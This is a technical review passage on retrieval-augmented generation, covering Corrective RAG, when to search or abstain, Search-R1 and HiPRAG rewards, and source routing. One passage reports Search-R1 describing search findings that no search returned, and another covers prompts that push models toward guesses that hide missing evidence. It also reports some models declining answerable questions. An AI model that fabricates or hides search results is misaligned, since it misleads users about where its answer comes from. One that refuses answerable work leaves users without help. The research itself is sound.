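Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) designed the system in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* for cases in which the retriever fails. They left the generator unchanged and placed a small model, the retrieval evaluator, between it and the retriever. The evaluator is a fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, about a ninth as many as Self-RAG's critic. It reads the question with one passage at a time, usually ten passages per question, and gives each pair a score from −1 to 1.

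Two thresholds turn the scores into an action. For PopQA, the upper threshold was 0.59 and the lower one was −0.99.

| Action | When it applies | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | At least one passage scores above the upper threshold | Filters the retrieved passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below the lower threshold | Discards them all and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Does both and combines the results |

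For example, the action is Correct if the best of the ten passages scores 0.7 and Ambiguous if it scores −0.2. These names are misleading because a high score means only that a passage seems relevant.

A lower threshold of −0.99 is almost the lowest possible score, so the program discards all the retrieved passages only when the evaluator rates every one as almost certainly irrelevant. Yan and colleagues first tried the system with just the Correct and Incorrect actions, and found that it depended too much on the evaluator being right. They then added Ambiguous, which keeps the filtered passages and also searches the web. Some later descriptions leave out the filtered passages. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, ambiguous documents lead to a web search in the same way as incorrect ones.

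Filtering works on pieces smaller than a passage. The program leaves a text of one or two sentences whole and cuts a longer one into strips of a few sentences each. The evaluator scores every strip against the question. The program drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most five of the others and joins them in order. On a long refund page, this could remove the paragraphs about monthly plans and keep the one about annual plans. It could also remove an important exception, such as "This does not apply to purchases made before March." That sentence mentions neither refunds nor annual plans, so it might score poorly if it falls in a strip of its own.

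For a web search, ChatGPT first turns the question into keywords, so "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The program sends these to Google, takes up to five results, and uses the evaluator again to select paragraphs from the pages. Yan and colleagues made it favour Wikipedia pages because web results can be biased or unreliable. The program has no other credibility check, so it assesses a page's credibility only by the site it comes from.

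### Filtering mattered more than any one action

Yan and colleagues tested Corrective RAG with two generators: plain Llama 2 7B and the model that Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG. To find out whether the web results alone explained the improvement, they also gave ordinary RAG web results for every question. These are the scores on PopQA:

| System | Plain Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG's trained model |
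| --- | --- | --- |
| RAG | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| RAG with web results | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Without filtering the retrieved passages | 49.8 | 54.2 |
| Without rewriting the question for web search | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| Without selecting paragraphs from web pages | 50.9 | 58.6 |
| Without the Correct action | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| Without the Incorrect action | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Without the Ambiguous action | 54.0 | 59.0 |

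With plain Llama 2, Corrective RAG scored 4.4 points higher than ordinary RAG. Web results alone accounted for 1.7 of those points, and grading and filtering accounted for the other 2.7. The gain is modest, and none of it comes from the model acting as an agent, because the model doesn't control the search.

With plain Llama 2, removing the filtering lowered the score by 5.1 points, while removing any one action lowered it by at most 1.7. Without filtering, the system scored slightly below ordinary RAG, even though it still graded the passages and searched the web. A relevance check that only decides between whole sets of passages may therefore help little if irrelevant sentences still reach the generator.

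Removing an action in this test changed little, though, because Yan and colleagues sent the questions that would have triggered Correct or Incorrect to Ambiguous, which filters the passages and searches the web anyway. In a harsher test, they used a single action for every question. With plain Llama 2, always filtering the original passages scored 52.4, always searching the web scored 47.0, and always doing both scored 52.7. Choosing between the actions scored 2.2 points higher than always doing both.

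Adding filtering to ordinary RAG raised the score by 1.9 points, but removing it from the complete system lowered the score by 5.1 points. How much filtering helps evidently depends on what else reaches the generator.

Corrective RAG also improved on ordinary RAG on the other three tasks. With plain Llama 2, it gained 10.6 points on PubHealth, 10.3 on ARC-Challenge and 2.8 on the factual accuracy of biographies.

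When Yan and colleagues ran Self-RAG on plain Llama 2, which had never learned the reflection tokens, its PopQA score fell from 54.9 to 29.0. Its PubHealth score fell from 72.4 to 0.7, while ordinary RAG scored 48.9 with the same model. Yan and colleagues found that the model usually failed to write either "true" or "false", so the 0.7 is weak evidence of how well it judged the passages. Self-RAG requires training each new generator first, while Corrective RAG can work with any generator.

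The two methods can also work together. Yan and colleagues gave Self-RAG the text that Corrective RAG had filtered or found on the web, and its PopQA score rose from 54.9 to 61.8. Its factual accuracy on biographies rose from 81.2 to 86.2, but its ARC-Challenge score did not improve. When they removed good passages to imitate a poor retriever, the combined system lost accuracy more slowly than Self-RAG alone.

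*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* roughly estimates that generating an answer took 0.36 seconds with ordinary RAG, 0.51 with Corrective RAG and 0.74 with Self-RAG. These times exclude retrieval and data processing, so they understate how long Corrective RAG takes when it has to search the web.

### What the evaluator recognises

Yan and colleagues compared how accurately their evaluator and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) judged retrieved passages on PopQA. The evaluator was right 84.3% of the time. ChatGPT scored 58.0% with a simple prompt, 62.4% when told to think step by step, and 64.7% when given examples.

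The comparison favours the evaluator, which was trained on the PopQA questions outside the test set, with passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject as positive examples. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such a passage is not always fully relevant. ChatGPT had to say whether a document held "exact information to answer the question", which is a stricter standard. Suppose the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation and the passage comes from his page but covers only his childhood. The passage would be labelled relevant in the training data, but a careful reader following ChatGPT's instructions would reject it. If the test used the same kind of label, as seems likely, that rejection would be counted as an error.

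Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested the published evaluator with a different generator, the small model Phi-3-mini. This version scored 54.4% on 1,385 PopQA questions, close to the original 54.9%. Vanilla RAG scored 51.4%, but the three-point gain is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from a single run and the vanilla system received only the top-ranked document, while Corrective RAG could choose from all of them.

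The system also achieved its main result without the fallback search. When Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search for the Ambiguous questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the gain on the 379 Ambiguous questions means about 14 more correct answers, which should have raised overall accuracy to about 55.4% unless the system did worse on other questions. The reproduction therefore supports the grading and filtering more than it supports the fallback.

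Yalavarthi used SHAP to estimate how much each word in the input raises or lowers the evaluator's score. The word "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 when the question about Henry Feilden came with his Wikipedia article, but lowered it by 0.280 when the question came with a passage about mitochondria. The question "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score even with a document that answered it, and the first part of the film's name lowered the score most.

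Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches the names of people and things, and does little to judge whether a passage answers the question. The analysis covers only nine cases, so it can't establish this by itself. But the training labels make it plausible, because a model that learns to recognise the page about a question's subject can do well by looking for the subject's name.

Questions about religion also fit this explanation, because an article about the right person may never mention that person's religion. The evaluator most often chose Correct for these questions, yet the system answered only 5% of the 40 correctly.

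Name matching should work badly on questions that contain no names. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the evaluator rated 88.3% Ambiguous. This may be partly because Yalavarthi kept the PopQA thresholds. Yan and colleagues had used 0.5 and −0.91 for science questions, which leave a narrower middle range and might have produced fewer Ambiguous results. Accuracy hardly differed between Corrective RAG (85.2%) and vanilla RAG (84.8%), a gap of about five questions, probably because Phi-3-mini could already answer most of the questions without retrieval.

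### Why the Correct group scored so well

The evaluator chose Correct for 754 of the PopQA questions in the reproduction, and the system answered 78.1% of them correctly. Yalavarthi calls this an improvement of 26.7 points over vanilla RAG's 51.4%. But vanilla RAG's figure is for the whole test, including questions for which the retriever found nothing useful, and it would presumably also do well on just those 754 questions.

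The totals give an idea of how much of the 26.7-point difference is real improvement. Corrective RAG answered about 753 questions correctly and vanilla RAG about 712, a gap of roughly 41. If the two systems did equally well outside the Correct group, vanilla RAG would have answered about 548 of the group's 754 questions correctly, or 73%. Corrective RAG's improvement within the group would then be between five and six points, and the rest of the difference would come from selecting easier questions. If Corrective RAG did worse than vanilla RAG on the other questions, its improvement within the group would be larger. Running vanilla RAG on the same 754 questions would measure the improvement directly.

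Accuracy also varied with the type of question. The evaluator mostly chose Correct for questions about countries, and the system answered 85.8% of all country questions correctly. Many of these are easy to answer without documents. When the evaluator rejected every passage and Phi-3-mini had to rely on memory, it still got 73% of the country questions right. Questions about authors, composers and directors mostly went to Ambiguous, and the system answered between 29% and 40% of them correctly. This difference between question types probably also explains why accuracy was unexpectedly higher for the Incorrect group (36.1%) than for the Ambiguous group (19.3%).

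The high score shows that the evaluator can sort questions by how likely the system is to answer them correctly, but not that checking the passages improved the answers. This sorting is useful because a company could show users the answers in the Correct group and send the others to a person.

### Do general models grade relevance better now?

General models have probably improved on the GPT-3.5 Turbo that Yan and colleagues tested, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that they judge relevance reliably. That evidence also comes from different tests, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 84.3% and 64.7% on PopQA.

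Jeong (2025), in *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to decide whether a retrieved document was relevant. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 13% to 77.5%, comparable to that of Llama-3.1-70B, a general model about 70 times larger that costs much more to run. However, more than a fifth of the documents the small grader accepted were irrelevant, and precision doesn't count the relevant documents that a grader wrongly rejects.

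Other researchers compare a model's relevance labels with those of human assessors. They often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of labels on which the two agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *TRUE* (2025), which tests a method of prompting models to judge relevance, reports values between about 0.20 and 0.45. If a person and a model each mark half the passages as relevant, these values correspond to agreement on 60% to 72.5% of the passages. A value of 1 is not a realistic target, because two people wouldn't agree perfectly either.

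Agreement also depends on what the model is told about the question. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) used topics from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, in which human assessors had already labelled the documents. The models' agreement with the assessors varied greatly with how the prompt described the topic. TREC topics can spell out what counts as relevant, but someone using a RAG system usually types one short question, so a grader in a working system may have less information than the models in this test. In most comparisons, open models agreed with the assessors more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, but those two are well behind current models, which may do better.

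Some researchers still prefer human assessors or specialised models. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Clarke and Dietz claim, in the title, that model-based assessment "still can't replace human relevance assessment". *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) cites another paper whose title ranks classifiers trained for a single topic above prompted models. Yan and colleagues found much the same with their small evaluator.

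Even a perfect relevance grader would not always pick the most helpful passages. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) argues that relevance depends only on the question and the document, while usefulness also depends on the model that reads the document. For example, a passage naming the capital of France is relevant to a question about it, but doesn't help a model that can already answer correctly. A weaker model might need the passage, but a grader that uses only the question and the passage would give it the same score for both models.

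## How does a system decide when to search and when to stop?

A system has to decide whether to search before it retrieves anything. If the model can already name the capital of France, for example, it shouldn't search for it. A relevance grader can't prevent that search, because it runs only after the passages arrive. After each search, the system has to decide whether to search again, answer, or report that it can't answer.

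### Weighing a search against its cost

A search is worth making if the expected gain in correctness is worth more than the search costs. Since a search can turn a right answer into a wrong one as well as the reverse, the condition is

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,h>\frac{c}{v}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model is right without searching, *g* is the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and *h* is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. *c* is the cost of the search, and *v* is the value of a correct answer.

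Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search corrects half of all wrong answers, makes 5% of right ones wrong and costs 2 cents, while a correct answer is worth a dollar. On the refund question, the model's chance *p* of being right without a search is perhaps 10%, so searching adds an expected 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.445 dollars, far more than the 0.02 it costs. On the capital of France, where *p* is 0.99, searching adds 0.005 − 0.0495 = −0.0445 dollars, so it would do harm even if it were free. With these numbers, the system should search whenever *p* is below about 87%.

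A designer can estimate *g* and *h* from past questions and look up the price of a search. Estimating *p* is harder because it changes with every question. The same condition applies to a second or third search, although *g* usually falls once the system has read the most obvious pages.

### Signals for when to search

One signal for when to search is the subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues, who collected the PopQA questions, proposed searching only when that popularity falls below a threshold. A program can check this before the model writes anything. The rule works less well for an obscure question about a famous person, such as the name of a president's dentist, and a company's popularity doesn't show whether the model knows its private refund terms.

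FLARE uses the model's own draft. A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, so if it drafts "The refund period is 30 days" and gives "30" a probability of 0.3, the number is close to a guess. FLARE searches when a token falls below a threshold, then rewrites the text. However, a low probability can also mean that the model was choosing between two equally good words. DRAGIN, a later method, reduces this problem by ignoring very common words, as Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*

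Adaptive-RAG uses a T5-large classifier to predict, from a question's wording alone, how much searching it needs. This takes little compute, but whether a question needs a search also depends on what the generator can answer without one. A classifier trained for a small generator would probably trigger many needless searches if used with a stronger one.

A system can also ask the model whether it knows the answer, and Self-RAG trains its model to reply with a special token. This takes little compute, but Tang and colleagues warn that a model's assessment of its own knowledge is unreliable. They consider agreement between answers a more robust signal. Rowen, for example, rephrases the question, poses it in English and Chinese and to different models, and searches if the answers disagree. This takes many model calls and can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

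### Do purpose-built methods beat simple uncertainty estimates?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight recent methods of this kind with 27 standard estimates of a model's uncertainty. They tested them all with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. One estimate, maximum entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens at each point in the answer and takes the highest value. If that value is too high, the system retrieves once and answers again.

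The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of searches per question:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Searches, TriviaQA | Searches, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never search | 44.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 1.39 | 2.85 |
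| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 2.06 | 2.92 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

On the two sets of simple questions, maximum entropy did about as well as the purpose-built methods and used fewer model calls. On TriviaQA, it searched on about one question in five and still scored above both fixed policies. A gap of one or two points is only five to ten questions, so the exact ranking means little, but the differences in model calls are large. The most elaborate version of Rowen scored 49.4% on Natural Questions with 55 model calls per question, while maximum entropy needed 1.7.

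Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple estimates also perform comparably on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. That seems too generous for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where maximum entropy scored about eight points below Adaptive-RAG and DRAGIN. Maximum entropy searched for nearly every question and did no better than always searching once. The other two could search several times, so their higher scores probably come more from the extra searches than from better decisions about whether to search.

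The study also measured how well each signal separated questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN gave the most correct answers of the methods in the table but scored only 0.52 on this measure, compared with 0.71 for maximum entropy. DRAGIN's advantage evidently didn't come from recognising which questions needed a search. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.78 on TriviaQA but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, worse than chance.

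More recent work on internal activations is more encouraging. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a study that used a model's activations to predict whether it needed a tool, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96. The model's written reasoning predicted this much less well. If these results hold, this information is often present in the model but doesn't affect what it does, which is a reason to train models directly on when to use tools.

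### How Search-R1 learns to search

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices in its more successful attempts more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this to search in *Search-R1*, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to search as often as it likes if it lacks some knowledge, and to answer when it needs nothing more.
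2. When the model finishes writing a query, the program pauses it, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers. The program ends the attempt after a fixed number of actions.
4. The program compares the answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
5. The training algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely.

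The last step skips the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them, and training on them would also adjust its tendency to produce those sentences itself. The 7B model averaged 43.1% across seven datasets with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

Ordinary RAG with the same size of model averaged 30.4%, and a model trained in a similar way but without search averaged 27.6%. Search and training therefore achieved much more together than either did alone. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained in the same way to answer from one fixed retrieval, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the model control the search. The gain was smaller for the 3B models, whose better version averaged 32.5%, compared with 27.0% for ordinary RAG.

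### Why a reward for the answer isn't enough

Jin and colleagues found that the 7B model searched more often as training went on. Their reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so extra searches don't lower it. Suppose the question is where the director of *Titanic* was born. In one attempt, the model looks up the director and then his birthplace, and answers correctly. In another, it does the same but repeats the second search three times. In a third, it answers correctly from memory. All three attempts earn a reward of 1, so training encourages the repeated searches as much as the useful ones. In a fourth, the model finds both pages but misreads one and answers incorrectly. This attempt earns 0, so training discourages its good searches too.

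Over thousands of attempts, training still favors useful searches because they appear more often in the successful ones, which is why the method works. But the model isn't penalized for a useless search that does no harm.

Penalizing every search discourages unnecessary ones, but it can also teach a model to avoid searching when it needs to. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead judges each step separately. To test whether a search was necessary, it gives the search query to the model as a standalone question, without retrieval. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that the answer matches what the model concluded after searching, the step counts as over-searching. For a step that relied on memory, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and logic, and an error counts as under-searching.

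The reward combines these judgements with the result:

$$R=0.8A+0.2F+0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct, *F* is 1 if the output has the required format, and *N*<sub>good</sub> is the number of the *N* steps with neither fault. A correct, well-formatted attempt with one needless search in four steps earns 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3, and it would have earned 1.4 without that search. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 however well the model searched, because the bonus for good steps requires a correct answer.

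With a 7B model, the bonus raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%. Over-searching fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of search steps, and under-searching fell from 43.3% to 32.6% of the steps that relied on memory. (*HiPRAG* also advertises a fall in over-searching from over 27%, but that compares it with a model from earlier work.) The separate effects of the two penalties are clearer in tests on a 3B model:

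| Training reward | Accuracy | Over-searching | Under-searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and format only | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Also penalises over-searching | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Also penalises under-searching | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Penalises both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from discouraging the model from relying on faulty memory. Penalising only needless searches slightly lowered accuracy and made the model search too rarely.

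Wu and colleagues used the same detectors for training and for measuring the two faults, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the fault rates. The over-search detector also compares the model's memory only with its conclusion, not with the correct answer. If the model remembers the old refund policy and the search returns the superseded page, the two agree and the detector counts the search as needless. It also counts a search that confirms a correct memory as needless, though a careful person might well have made that search.

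Other methods reward different things. IKEA, according to *SAAS* (2026), favours parametric knowledge and searches only when that knowledge is insufficient. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from searching. It rewards the model when its breakdown of a question matches one written by people, and teaches it to search by imitating good examples.

### Questions that have no answer

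Over-searching is most harmful when no search could succeed. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones are about the future, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or omit essential information, such as which Georgia is meant. The right response to these is to abstain, which here includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

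Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the reported rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop, falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell much less on average. Search therefore did modest harm to abstention in most of these models, which already answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions without it.

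The increase in tokens used per correct response was more consistent. Xie and colleagues add the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, then divide by the number of correct responses. Search doubled this figure on average, from 382 to 765. For o4-mini-deep-research, it reached about 38,900. When they let o4-mini make up to 19 rounds of searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven rounds, while its abstention rate kept falling.

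Unanswerable questions are difficult for these systems partly because people write far less about what is unknown than about what is known. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup, for example, returns many pages about football but few that explain why the question can't be answered yet. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the evidence retrieved for a question indicated this, models abstained about 90% of the time or more, compared with less than 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer.

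Including examples of good abstention in the prompt raised the average abstention rate for six models from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. Adding ten documents per question to the corpus, explaining that the question had no answer, raised the rate by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the retriever may have ranked these documents too low for them to reach the models.

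### Do current models admit that a search failed?

These are mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested newer ones in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They took 557 questions with known answers and deleted the passages containing those answers from an index of Wikipedia, so a model could be right only from memory. An ordinary search tool hides the gap, because it still returns its five best passages. They also tried an instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, and a tool that reported finding nothing reliable. These are the percentages of abstentions on Natural Questions and HotpotQA:

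| Model | Ordinary tool | With the instruction | Tool reports failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 / 41.3 | 33.5 / 51.0 | 99.6 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 / 40.7 | 24.9 / 47.3 | 34.2 / 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 11.3 / 16.7 | 1.6 / 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 21.4 / 20.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | – | 0.8 / 0.7 |

Apart from Search-R1, which almost never abstained, the strongest models abstained least. With the ordinary tool, Opus 5.5 gave wrong or hedged answers to about half the questions but answered about 41% correctly from memory. Users who only want the right answer might accept those results, but users who want an answer from the company's documents would not, because the reply may not be based on any source.

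Telling the model that the search had failed worked very well for the Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. However, the tool in this test had information about which questions had no answer, while a real tool has to predict this. When Chandradevan and colleagues instead had a language model judge the passages, the tool refused at least once on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

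Current models can abstain often in other settings. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on satellite images and let them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. On the questions where that was correct, ten models chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs. Some models chose it too readily. GPT-6 Astra declined 39% of the questions that asked it to recognise something, usually after two or three tool calls and mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

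### Searching too little, or for too long

Failing to search can reduce accuracy more than searching unnecessarily. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, GPT-5.1-search averaged fewer than two searches per question and did poorly, while deep research agents searched more and did better.

More searching doesn't reliably lead to better answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the most accurate agent tested, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. Weak agents may search more because they are having trouble with the question.

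*SearchAuditor* (2026) helps reconcile these results by examining why long searches fail. Only 22.8% of the failures happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. That share was about 30% for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most, but the agents that searched most more often lost track of possible answers or of one of the question's conditions. Extra searches can supply missing evidence, but they also give the agent more text to manage.

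Agents also rarely detected their own errors. After the decisive error, they made 16.7 more tool calls on average and used nearly half of all the tokens in the failed runs. A limit on searches would have prevented much of this extra work, but it wouldn't have corrected the answers.

### When is the evidence enough?

A sufficiency check needs a definition of "enough". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

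The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it while answering. It also doesn't require the information to be true, so the superseded refund page is sufficient for the question of how long customers have, even though its answer is wrong.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition of sufficient context to 115 difficult, human-labelled examples, and it classified 93% correctly. A cruder test, which looks for the known correct answer in the text, was right on 81%. Gemini classified 55.4% of the examples from MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, as having insufficient context.

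In tests by Joren and colleagues, models given insufficient context answered wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions. Yet they also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Memory explains some of these correct answers, but models still gave correct answers after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without any documents. Incomplete evidence can still narrow the options or fill a gap in what the model knows.

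A system that refuses to answer whenever the evidence is insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when the system should answer by combining a judgment of whether the evidence was sufficient with the model's confidence. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%.

### Making it worthwhile to abstain

The decision to abstain is another comparison of gains and costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)λ from answering, so it should answer only if

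$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold for answering rather than abstaining is a 50% chance of being right if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and 80% if it loses four times as many. Search-R1's reward doesn't penalize wrong answers (λ = 0), so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3% to 14% after at most 100 steps of training with Search-R1's method. This fits the table above, where Search-R1 almost never abstained even when the tool reported failure.

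Adding a penalty, λ, for wrong answers doesn't automatically solve the problem. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong, each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever the size of λ, because λ cancels out. With a penalty of only 0.1, this led a model to abstain on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues restored the effect of λ by leaving out the division.

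The value of abstaining depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) paired answerable questions with unanswerable versions, so a program that always abstained would score 50. Nine of the eleven existing systems it tested scored below 50 on two datasets. Its own system, which searches for each thing the answer requires, beat Search-R1 only when at least 1%, 12% or 19% of the questions were unanswerable, depending on the dataset.

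### Prompts that rule out "I don't know"

A system that checks whether it has enough evidence can still give an answer that hides what it failed to find. APEX-Searcher splits a question into smaller ones and answers them in turn. For each, it prompts the model to decide whether it can answer from what it has already gathered or needs to retrieve more. If the model decides it can answer, APEX-Searcher prompts it to give its "BEST INFERENCE", choose the more likely option for yes-or-no questions, and "be specific and decisive".

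The second prompt runs only after the check has judged the knowledge sufficient, so the design is less contradictory than it sounds. But Chen and colleagues say they want a decisive answer even when the information is incomplete. If the check wrongly approves the evidence, the next prompt doesn't let the model say that the evidence is insufficient. The search loop has a similar gap, because the program asks for an answer whether the loop ended because the model had enough information, reached the limit on searches or ran a search that returned nothing new.

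Suppose the system searches for last year's refund period, finds nothing, and guesses 14 days. It stores the question and the guess as accumulated knowledge, in the same form as an answer found in a document. It then finds that the current period is 14 days and concludes that nothing has changed. APEX-Searcher does give its final answer a confidence score, but the score depends partly on the absence of uncertain language, and the prompt already discourages such language.

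None of this lowers APEX-Searcher's benchmark scores, because every question has an answer and an abstention scores the same as a mistake. It averaged 37.6% with a 7B model, compared with 20.0% for standard RAG. In the software company's case, though, the customer should know that the policy is missing.

Search-R1 made up findings as well as guessing. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, the model answered some questions wrongly after the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable. In 72% of those cases, the model's reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. One such description began "I found out that" after four failed searches in a row.

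A system can avoid this by keeping the result of each sufficiency check and passing it on to the user. In the refund example, it could reply that it found a current policy of 14 days but no policy from last year, so it can't tell whether the period has changed.

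## How does a system choose where to look and which results to read?

Once a system has decided to search, it needs a collection, a query, and a way to choose which results to read in full. Vanilla RAG fixes all three in advance, but an agent can choose them as it works. An agent's mistakes in these choices are hard to correct later, because checks for relevance, credibility and support can examine only the documents the search retrieved.

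### Choosing a collection

Researchers studied how to choose which collections to search long before language models. In federated search, one program sends a query to several separate search engines and merges the results. Querying every engine wastes time when most have nothing useful, so in the 1990s researchers began to keep a short statistical description of each collection, such as how many of its documents contain each word. They used these descriptions to rank the collections against the query before searching.

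A RAG system may have to choose among very different kinds of sources. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a financial analyst's assistant looks for the company's leave policy in a document store, yesterday's Federal Reserve announcement on the web, revenue by region in a database, and the workings of a login system in an index of the company's code. This choice is usually called routing. Keyword rules are fast but fail on ambiguous questions. If a software company sends every message containing "refund" to its policy pages, a customer who asks "Has my refund gone through?" gets the refund policy, although the answer is in the payments database. A small trained classifier takes under 10 milliseconds but needs labelled examples. A language model can also choose the source, which probably suits a changing set of sources, because a designer can add one by describing it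 in the prompt.

*ORDER* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) tested routing on three French sources from 1887: parliamentary debate transcripts and two newspapers with opposing politics. Each question needed two documents from different sources. The debates are more than 30 times larger than the two newspapers combined, and they supplied 80.6% of the top three results from ordinary retrieval even when a question needed only the newspapers.

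The system always searches both newspapers, and a small classifier uses the question's vector to decide whether to search the debates too. The system then divides the places in the results evenly among the chosen collections so that the largest can't take them all. With ten places and three collections, one gets four and the others get three each. Together, the two steps raised recall in the top three results from 37.7% to 53.7% and the share of correct answers from 31.0% to 48.1%.

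The test suited this design. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the 438 test questions, but it had trained on 437 others from the same set. An even split also works well when every question needs two sources, but it would waste places on a question that one source can answer. Still, a fixed program can evidently choose sources well without any control by the language model when its designer knows the collections and the kinds of question in advance.

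If a router picks one source before searching, the system can't check whether another source had better results. *RealRoute* (2026) uses a retrieve-then-verify design that can fetch candidates from each source and then decide which to keep. This takes more searches but makes a wrong first guess less harmful. *R³AG* (2026) routes among retrievers instead of collections. It estimates how good each retriever's results will be and how much they will help the generator, and it handles whether to search at all as a special case of the same choice.

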